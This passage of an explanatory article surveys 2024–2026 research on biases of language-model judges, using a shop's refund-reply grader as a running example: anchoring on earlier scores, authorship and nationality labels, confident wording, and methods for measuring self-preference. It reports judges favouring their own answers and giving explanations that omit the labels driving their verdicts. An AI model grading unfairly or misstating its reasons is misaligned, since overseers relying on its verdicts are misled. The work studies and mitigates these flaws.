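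The simplest way to keep one score from affecting the next is to ask for each in its own call. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on student essays and found that separate calls halved halo, the tendency of one overall impression to influence the scores on separate criteria. The remaining half presumably reflects the judge's general impression of the essay, since no earlier score was visible. A first comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained examiners, but a closer check found no credible evidence that they showed more. For the shop, separate calls make most sense for criteria where a mistake is expensive, such as the refund date.

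### Earlier items in a batch

To save money, developers sometimes have a judge grade many items in one long conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how this affects yes-or-no verdicts. Twelve models decided whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 other items and their verdicts, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split.

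In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common verdict differed from the one it gave in an empty context. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because borderline items can get different verdicts even without any history. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, so moderately shorter batches don't prevent the effect. In standardised terms, the effect was about twice as large on items where the model was initially very unsure, which are the items where a developer most needs a judge.

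Code was the most affected subject in Temkit's experiment, with 29.3% of verdicts changing, but the least affected in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. The kind of task evidently does not reliably predict how strongly a judge will anchor. Temkit mainly advises giving each item its own context when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. The shop's judge should therefore grade each reply in a separate conversation, even when a whole morning's replies are about refunds and the same policy applies.

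### Why the judge's explanation won't reveal the problem

A developer might hope to detect anchoring by reading the judge's explanation. If it discusses only the reply and the policy, perhaps the earlier score of 9 had no influence.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that attaching labels or meaningless badges to the texts being compared changed the models' explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. They had five small models compare two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. For two of the five models, a noticeable share of the explanations took on wording that fitted the label. These results come from an automatic measure of similarity, so they are only a rough indication, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

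The researchers also tested a stricter procedure, in which the judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores from those notes alone and may not change them. In one test the models saw swapped labels and then the correct ones. They changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 5 to 22% with the stricter procedure. Some of that stability arose because the stricter procedure usually led the judge to call the two paraphrases equal, which was correct but left few preferences to reverse. Merely asking the judge to reason through a list of criteria made almost no difference.

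It is reasonable to have the judge write down its evidence before scoring, which in the kettle case would make it quote the line about ten days. This can't replace hiding the score, because a judge with the 9 in its prompt can still pick quotations that support that score.

### When it helps to show a score

Some scores belong in the prompt. A graded example, such as a reply to last month's complaint with the score it received, can show the judge what a 4 or an 8 should look like. The example anchors the judge on purpose, but unlike the generator's own score, it contains no verdict on the reply being graded.

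The measured benefit of giving the judge an example is small. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave judges four answers to a question and checked whether the best answer received the highest score. For GPT-5.4, it did in 71.7% of cases without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. The margin of error on the first figure alone is about two points. When they averaged eight calls for each answer, the example added almost nothing (81.7% against 81.5%).

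This test may understate the value of graded examples. It only checks which of four answers scores highest, so an example that moved all the scores up or down together wouldn't change the result. The shop compares one score with a fixed pass mark, so the overall level matters there. Xu and colleagues found a different benefit. Judges tend to favour score options in certain positions in the rubric's list, and two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced this tendency by about a third.

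An earlier rating of the same text by someone competent is a harder case, because throwing it away would be wasteful. Ofqual's sighted reviewers had such ratings and did better than lone blind markers. Kapetanovic and colleagues also acknowledge research in which earlier ratings helped human raters whose individual judgments were noisy.

But using a rating doesn't require showing it. Suppose that a blind judge and an earlier rater both make errors, that neither is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average is then

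combined score = (1 − w) × blind score + w × earlier score, with w = V_judge / (V_judge + V_earlier),

where V is the variance of each grader's errors. If the judge is typically off by one point and the earlier rater by two, the variances are 1 and 4, and the earlier score gets a weight of 1/5. A developer can estimate these figures from past cases and apply the formula after the judge has finished. If the judge has already seen the earlier score, that score has an unknown weight in the grade before any averaging begins, and the developer can't take it out again. Ofqual's blind pairs followed the same principle, with a discussion in place of the formula.

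The kettle reply's 9 doesn't meet the formula's conditions, because generators tend to rate their own work too highly, and if the judge is the same model, it is likely to share some of the generator's errors. The 9 is more like a mark that an exam candidate has written on their own script than one given by a trained outside examiner.

### Storing the 9 and comparing later

The shop's software can separate the generator's reply from its score as soon as the response arrives. It saves the 9 in a database next to the reply's order number, and sends the judge only the complaint, the policy, the reply and the rubric. The judge finds that two days does not match the policy, and the reply goes to a human agent. The software compares the two results only after that. Ordinary code should do this comparison, because asking a third model call to decide between the two scores would put the 9 back in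 a prompt.

If the generator rewrites the reply, it should receive the judge's objection so that it can fix the date, but the next judge shouldn't receive the objection, the failed score or the words "attempt 2". Including that history would almost exactly recreate the situation that Kapetanovic and colleagues set up. On their summary, GPT-4.1's average grade was 4.25 without the history and 3.82 with it, on a scale where 4 was a pass. A corrected reply could fail in the same way, and a human agent would then spend time on a message that was ready to send.

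The stored self-scores become useful once there are many of them. Suppose the generator has given itself at least 8 on 950 of 1,000 replies. If the blind judge fails 200 of those 950 (21%) and 12 of the other 50 (24%), the self-score barely predicts the judge's verdict, and the shop can stop asking for it. If the judge instead fails 40 of the other 50 (80%), a low self-score is a good reason to send a reply straight to a person.

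The shop could also run the missing experiment on its own data by having the judge grade a few hundred stored replies, each several times with the 9 in the prompt and several times without, leaving everything else the same. The average difference is how much the self-score shifts that judge's grades. To find out which set of grades is more accurate, the shop would also need people to grade a sample of the replies without seeing either score.

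## Removing authorship labels and statements of confidence

The shop's software has deleted the score of 9, but other material can express the same opinion in words. The judge might still receive the author's name, a label such as "your own answer", the generator's reasoning, or a closing note such as "Checked against the policy, ready to send". The reply itself can also sound confident ("will definitely") or hedged ("should probably").

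If the output closes with a statement of confidence, that statement reveals about as much of the generator's opinion to the judge as the generator's own score would. The developer can delete the author's name without losing anything, but the statement of confidence is part of the text the customer will read.

### Lists of story ingredients instead of prose

The effect of authorship is hard to measure on ordinary text because models' answers also differ in style and quality. Chae and colleagues avoided the style problem by using a task that involves no writing. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and had each model pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which produced 300 lists. The same ten models then graded every list three times without being told which model had made it, using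 four 7-point scales that included originality and coherence.

The lists still differed from model to model. A simple classifier that compared each list with the others identified which model wrote it 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher average scores than other models' lists. This isn't necessarily favouritism. Kimi K2.6 rated its own lists 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's lists highly too. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers fitted this model:

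score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + list

"own" is 1 if the judge chose the list itself and 0 otherwise. The last three terms account for how strict each judge is, how well each model chooses, and repeated grades of the same list. β_S is then the number of points judges add to their own lists.

With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between lists, and at least 81% of their grades on every scale fell on two neighbouring scores. Without these two, β_S was +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

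The average bias can be near zero even when some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average of +0.181 was no longer statistically significant, but the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. A developer who uses one judge therefore can't assume that its bias is zero.

The lists contained no prose by the models, so the judges had no phrasing of their own to recognise. The experiment therefore shows only that they did not, on average, favour their own choice of content. They might still favour a paragraph written in their own style, as the kettle reply would be if the same model generated and judged it. The models also chose inconsistently, so a judge was often grading a list that it would not have chosen again. The average overlap between two lists by the same model (shared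 sentences as a percentage of all the sentences in either list) ranged from 7% for Mistral Large 3 to 41% for GPT-5.5, compared with about 5% expected from random picking.

### The same list under two labels

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. They matched each judge's own lists with other models' lists that the judge had graded almost identically when it saw no label, making 40 pairs per judge. The prompt then described each list either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. These were the average scores:

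| Who really chose the list | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the real author made practically no difference. All ten judges scored lists higher under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled grades, six judges raised their scores for "your own selection" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "your own selection", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another language model". Because "another language model" can itself lower scores, a developer who adds it to make a judge stricter may get lower scores for a reason unrelated to the text.

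The missing prose matters less here because a developer can attach the same label to any kind of output. The researchers repeated the experiment with prose, using 90 research proposals that a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story lists. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but scores for feasibility fell by 0.116.

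### Why other experiments disagree

Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship had little effect. They had models rate the risk of insecure patches, using prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale.

The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to. The half-point effect that Khullar and colleagues considered weak is 5% of their ten-point scale, which lies between Chae and colleagues' two results. Khullar and colleagues called it weak because ratings shifted far more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues made no such comparison, and they collected enough grades to detect a small shift.

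If there is a real difference, it could have several causes:

- **Task:** An insecure patch contains a flaw that the judge can find. Nothing in a list of story ingredients settles how original it is, so a label has more room to affect the grade.
- **Wording:** Chae and colleagues' published example of the "own" label adds that the judge had picked these sentences as the most useful for a story. This presents the list as a considered choice, whereas Khullar and colleagues' prompts only stated who had produced the patch.
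- **Question:** One experiment asked about risk and the other about merit. The drop in feasibility scores shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the question.
- **Models:** Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and Chae and colleagues mostly tested newer ones.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The task seems the most likely explanation, because in experiments other labels have also had larger effects on creative writing than on factual answers.

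Telling a model that it wrote a text can also lower its rating of that text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements about politics, health and society. Three of the four agreed less when the prompt said that the model had written the statement itself than when it gave no source. The study measured agreement rather than quality, and agreement was already mostly above 90%, which left little room for an increase. Still, the result is a reason to delete "your own answer" from the prompt rather than subtract a fixed correction from the grade, because subtracting would add to the error if the label had lowered the grade.

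### Human, expert or language model

Other labels describe the kind of author. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the texts in 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the prompt stated where each text came from, for example "Response 1 was written by a human author." The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

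GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when that story was labelled as human-written and the second as written by a language model, but 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 83% and 61%. On explanatory answers the shifts were only 4 and 6 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judges generally preferred the expert label, followed by human, language model and unknown source, although the expert label appeared only on explanatory answers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, reports a shift of 45 points between the human and language-model labels when Gemma 3 27B compared stories.

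In Germani and Spitale's experiment, attributing a statement to a person rather than a language model changed agreement by less than one percentage point. Nationality mattered much more. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered the agreement of DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.18% overall and by 24.43% on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% for "a person from China".

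Model names had a smaller effect in an older experiment. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o changed 13.2% of its choices when the prompt named well-known models as the authors. It changed 7.5% when the researchers simply asked again, so the names account for about 6 percentage points at most. The other five judges showed smaller differences.

Judges' explanations do not always mention the labels that the judges used. *The Silent Judge* found no explanation that mentioned the label. In the follow-up, at most 2% of explanations mentioned the human and language-model labels, but Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's level of education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers. In the Taiwan example, DeepSeek Reasoner also explained that it would expect a Chinese person to support the One-China principle.

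A judge's mention of an author label in its explanation doesn't prove that the label affected its decision. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, yet swapping that label hardly changed its choices. Grading the same texts with and without the label is a more reliable check, which Germani and Spitale also recommend in a summary published by the German science news service idw.

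### Confident and hedged wording

Confidence can also be part of the text being graded. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how it affects scores, using 504 papers from ICLR, a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in confident language and once with hedges such as "may" or "appears", with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six models then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

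| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

The wording often determined whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a paper. The model accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Gemini had the weakest preference for confident wording, and its scores for an unchanged paper varied the most.

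The models seem to penalise hedging more than they reward confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions were much further from normal writing. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested. Removing words that emphasise certainty significantly changed the scores only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

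Some of this penalty may be reasonable. An author who is "seeking to preserve" something claims less than one who is "preserving" it, and an automatic check found the hedged versions somewhat less consistent with the originals (0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones). When the researchers removed the hedging and emphasis, that figure rose to 0.935, so most of the gap came from the wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar penalty in a much smaller test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded confident and hedged versions of job interview answers with the same technical content. It credited none of the hedged answers with clear understanding, but praised five of the eleven confident ones as exceptional or deep.

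A judge biased against hedging might grade a false promise of a two-day refund higher than the shop's correct reply, "Refunds can take up to ten days," because the correct reply sounds less certain. The software can't remove this difference, because the customer will read those words. Grading the refund period as a separate criterion leaves less room for tone to affect the verdict. The shop can also write a few dozen replies in both tones and check whether the grades differ.

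### Claims of success and the generator's reasoning

"Checked against the policy, ready to send" is both a statement of confidence and an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that can use tools, describes a judge that had to decide whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but its prompt also contained a false remark from an earlier "expert" check, and it failed the agent anyway. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the remark. This is a single example, and the remark was a criticism rather than praise, but it shows that letting a judge check the facts doesn't always protect it from the influence of such remarks.

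Praise could also lower an answer's score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores fell by 0.79 points when an otherwise identical answer carried a marker of authority, and by 0.57 points when it carried a marker of refinement. Human ratings changed by no more than 0.30 points. When Ye and colleagues showed judges an answer's revision history, average scores changed by between −5.5% and +2.2%, depending on the judge. The shop can't easily predict whether a closing claim would raise or lower a particular judge's score, but it can avoid the problem by deleting the claim.

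When a generator's claim points to useful evidence, the software should give the judge that evidence instead of the claim. For example, if the generator looked up an order, the judge should receive the order record, not the generator's statement that it checked. The judge should also receive the evidence for facts in the generator's reasoning, but not the reasoning itself, because it can contain text that sways the judge towards approval, intentionally or not.

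### Disguising the style

A judge that is the same model as the generator may recognise the writing even without labels, notes or reasoning. Mahbub and Feng tested whether disguising the style helps. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave a short reason for each answer. A judge then chose between its own answer and another model's. Cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right are the most useful, because preferring its own answer is then clearly a mistake.

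In one experiment, a third model replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms. Judges then generally recognised their answers less often, and they chose the correct answer more often. When the judge's own answer was wrong, accuracy rose modestly, from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2 and from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small, but both still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality. The change also affected judges much less when the altered answer wasn't their own, so hiding authorship probably explains most of the improvement.

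Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference and self-recognition both increased, although self-preference should have fallen further if style were its only cause. They attribute this to the judge relying on content once the styles match and picking the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own.

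The two methods aren't directly comparable, because one changed the judge's answer and the other changed its competitor's. A poor paraphrase might also have made the competing answer worse. But a further test suggests that style and belief both matter. The researchers swapped the reasons, so that the other model's correct choice came with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges picked the correct choice more often, even though it contradicted their own choice.

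A developer can delete a label and partly disguise a style, but can't hide a belief that the generator and judge share, because it is part of the content. If both assume that refunds take two days, the kettle reply will seem plausible to the judge whoever appears to have written it. The best protection is to give the judge the policy. Chae and colleagues may have found so little self-preference without labels partly because their judges had no style to recognise and probably no firm beliefs, since their choices varied so much.

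Rewording the shop's reply also prevents the judge from properly assessing its tone, because the customer receives the original wording. A reworded copy could still work for checking the refund period.

### What to remove, keep or rewrite

The last column of this table shows what the judge would lose if the software left out each field.

| Field | What to do | What removing it loses |
|---|---|---|
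| Name of the generator's model | Remove from the prompt, but keep in the database | Nothing the judge needs, though the shop needs the name to compare models later |
| "Your own answer" or "another language model" | Remove | Nothing about the quality of the reply |
| Author's expertise, nationality or other background | Remove | A hint about reliability when the judge can't check the facts |
| Closing claim of success | Remove | A clue about what the generator checked |
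| Confidence stated in notes outside the reply | Remove, and store with the self-score | A warning about which details may be wrong |
| Generator's reasoning | Remove, but rewrite any necessary facts as plain statements with their source | The explanation for an unusual decision, and a chance to spot a faulty step |
| Confident or hedged wording in the reply | Keep | Part of what the customer will read, including any false certainty |
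| Style of the reply | Keep when grading tone; a reworded copy can work for factual checks | The basis for judging tone |
| Customer's message, refund policy and order record | Keep | The evidence that shows whether the reply is correct |

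## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge may still favour replies from its own model even when the shop's software hides each reply's author and self-score. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to separate this bias from a justified preference for better answers, and their corrected estimates of the bias are often much smaller than the early ones.

### Recognition and familiarity

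Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could pick out their own news summaries and also favoured them, and that the two were correlated. This suggested that judges favour their own work because they recognise it, but it doesn't prove it. A model with a distinctive style might recognise and like that style without either causing the other. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an added control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and got a very different result.

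Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another cause in the same year. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, they found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of 1/10, it is 10. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model builds its text from tokens it considers likely. On this account a judge likes familiar text, whoever wrote it, and its own text is simply the most familiar.

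The evidence that perplexity explains the bias is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that the bias was associated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output and with the length of that output, but less strongly with perplexity. The other main possible explanations are a belief shared by the judge and generator, as the disguised-style experiments suggested, and the judge's inability to tell which answer is right.

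### Why a count of wins can't show bias

The obvious test is to have a judge compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it picks its own. Suppose that three judges each compare 100 pairs, and each picks its own answer 70 times:

| Judge | Pairs in which its own answer is better | Picks its own when it is better | Picks its own when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 |
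| B | 50 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

Judge A makes no mistakes, judge B favours its own answers, and judge C is too hard on its own. All three pick their own answers 70% of the time, so this self-win rate alone doesn't show which judges are biased.

### Subtracting the verdict of other judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality with "gold" judgments, which came from three models unrelated to the ones they were testing: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

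DBG = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick that answer

If the gold judges are right, judge A scores 0, judge B +20 points and judge C −10.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs. Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But the gold judges picked Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so if anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

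To check the gold judges, people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. They preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs, and the gold judges preferred it in 66. The people and the gold judges agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, but their totals were close because some of their disagreements cancelled out.

The same cancelling can happen inside the DBG score. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it in 55 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. The judge has picked its own answer 70 times, so its DBG score is 0, even though it chose that answer in half the pairs where it was worse.

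The score also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With b = 0.5, a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50% when the answers are equally good (δ = 0). When its own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias only raises the figure from 95% to 97%, so a strong model compared with weak ones will look nearly unbiased.

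Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether style contributes to the bias. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same catchy style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias fits the view that style is only one of several causes.

### Ranking one answer with its own model and with others

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used other judges in a different way. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

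rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive rank bias means a model placed its own answer closer to the top. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32.

These values aren't fully comparable between models, because an answer can't rise above first place. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its rank bias of 0.97, which looks moderate, is close to the largest it could have had.

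GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked the same answers 2.22 places higher. Terra probably grades all answers strictly, including its own. A developer who compared only the scores would conclude that Terra underrates its own answers. The shop uses scores with a fixed pass mark, so it needs to know how strictly its judge scores other models' replies before it can interpret the scores the judge gives its own.

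This design can't show which judge is right, because the doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete. It also can't distinguish favouritism from a preference for a certain style of answer. Judges in this experiment preferred long answers, and a model that writes long answers and values length more than other judges do would rank its own work highly for that reason alone.

### Questions with a correct answer

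Other judges are unnecessary when a computer can check who is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. The most informative cases are those in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is correct, because there is then no good reason for the judge to prefer its own:

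harmful self-preference = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the other is correct

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.795 on the mathematics problems. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked that answer 86% of the time.

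Those two figures are compatible. Suppose a model is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, and picks its own answer in 94 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. It is then right in 94 of the 98 pairs where it picks its own answer (96%), but its harmful self-preference is 80% (4 of 5). The first figure is reassuring to someone ranking models, but the second matters more to the shop, whose judge has to catch the few bad replies.

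### Replacing the wrong answer with someone else's

A judge that answered a question incorrectly probably doesn't know the correct answer, so it may choose the wrong option regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who can't solve a problem and has to guess when it appears as multiple choice. A measure of harmful self-preference would count every wrong guess as bias.

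Their control is simple. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a correct one. It then compares the same correct answer with a wrong answer from another model. The difference is the part that depends on whose answer it is:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Here are the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam (the third column is the second minus the fourth):

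| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess (percentage points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |

Most of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. But all five differences are statistically significant, so some real self-preference remains.

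The control changes how some earlier results look. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data from *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5 0.5B picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so it was choosing essentially at random. Its DBG score in the original paper was 41.7 points, which looks like extreme favouritism, because its answers were so weak that random choice picked them far more often than they deserved.

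They also reran Mahbub and Feng's experiment, which used synonyms and disguised style, and the excess was below zero for two of the three judges. On the news summaries that had started the discussion, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries. This last result needs some caution because a newer model, GPT-5.2, decided which summaries were worse, and the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3. Two summaries can both lose to the same competitor without being equally bad, so the substitutes may have been better than GPT-4's summaries.

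An excess could also arise if the judge makes the same mistake when grading as it did when answering. If it gets 12 both times, it will favour its own wrong answer of 12 over a correct 15, but that mistake wouldn't make it favour another model's wrong answer of 9. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so the remaining bias seems to involve more than agreement with the final answer.

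### What the 89.6% means

The best-known number in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, has conflicting descriptions in two versions of the abstract. In the earlier version, the confound "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". In the final version, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, only 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". A reader could easily take this to mean that these examples contain nearly all the self-preference.

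The final paper supports the earlier reading. Its introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and its conclusion puts the part that exceeds the control at 10.4%. The share of the original self-preference that the control removed can also be calculated for each of the 50 combinations of judge and dataset in the results table, leaving out the news summaries, and it too averages 89.6%.

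The 51% is instead the share of results that are still statistically significant. In the table, 28 of 54 combinations are, this time including the summaries. A bias can lose most of its size and still be detectable. According to the conference page's summary for lay readers, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. That can't be right if about half of the results remain significant.

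Later papers are therefore correct to cite 89.6% as the share explained by the confound, but that figure is an average of percentages, some of which exceed 100. Llama 3.2 3B went from 18.7% to an excess of −12.6 points on MMLU, which counts as a 167% reduction. Such cases raise the average and obscure the results for judges like Qwen2.5 72B, which kept almost a third of its apparent bias. Nearly all the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

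### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of about equal quality on tasks without a correct answer. Twenty models answered 100 everyday instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored each answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers formed an equal pair if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

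Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that didn't, always in both orders:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of outside pairs in which it picks a designated answer in both orders

The second term corrects for inconsistent judges. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the designated answer in 43.4% of outside pairs. Either answer in such a pair can be the designated one, so it made the same choice in both orders in about 87% of pairs. An equally consistent judge with no bias would pick its own answer in about 43% of pairs. LongCat picked its own in 74.1%, so its bias was +0.307.

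Seventeen of the twenty models had a significant bias. Eight favoured themselves, and nine favoured the others.

The subtraction can't completely remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it also removes these. Suppose a judge favours long answers and also writes them. In pairs without the judge's own answer, the designated answer is the longer one about half the time, so the preference cancels out. When a pair includes the judge's own answer, that answer is usually the longer one, so the preference is counted as self-preference.

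The answers in each pair were also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. When three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. That is good agreement for deliberately difficult cases, but some paired answers may still have differed in quality.

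### Yes-or-no criteria that a program can check

One might expect bias to disappear when the rubric leaves nothing to taste. Pombal and colleagues tested this with instructions such as "no commas" and with programming problems for which the judge had to decide whether a program passes a particular test. Ordinary code determined the correct verdict. For each of twelve judges, the researchers looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway:

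self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the written instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

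The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and the ratio compares two kinds of rare error. If a judge passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own, the ratio is 20. The comparison also has the weakness that Roytburg and colleagues had pointed out. GPT-5 couldn't solve the problems behind its own failures, but it could solve many of the problems that the other models failed.

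Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for this by grouping the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74, but GPT-oss-120B's dropped to 1.13. However, the groups reflect what is hard for the average judge, not for GPT-5 in particular. Comparing equally wrong programs for the same problem would be a better test.

The test for subjective criteria used medical conversations from HealthBench, with the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. Relative to how it graded models in general, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. Criteria about communication or referring patients to emergency care produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. So did criteria that describe a fault, where the judge has to mark the fault as present in the answer.

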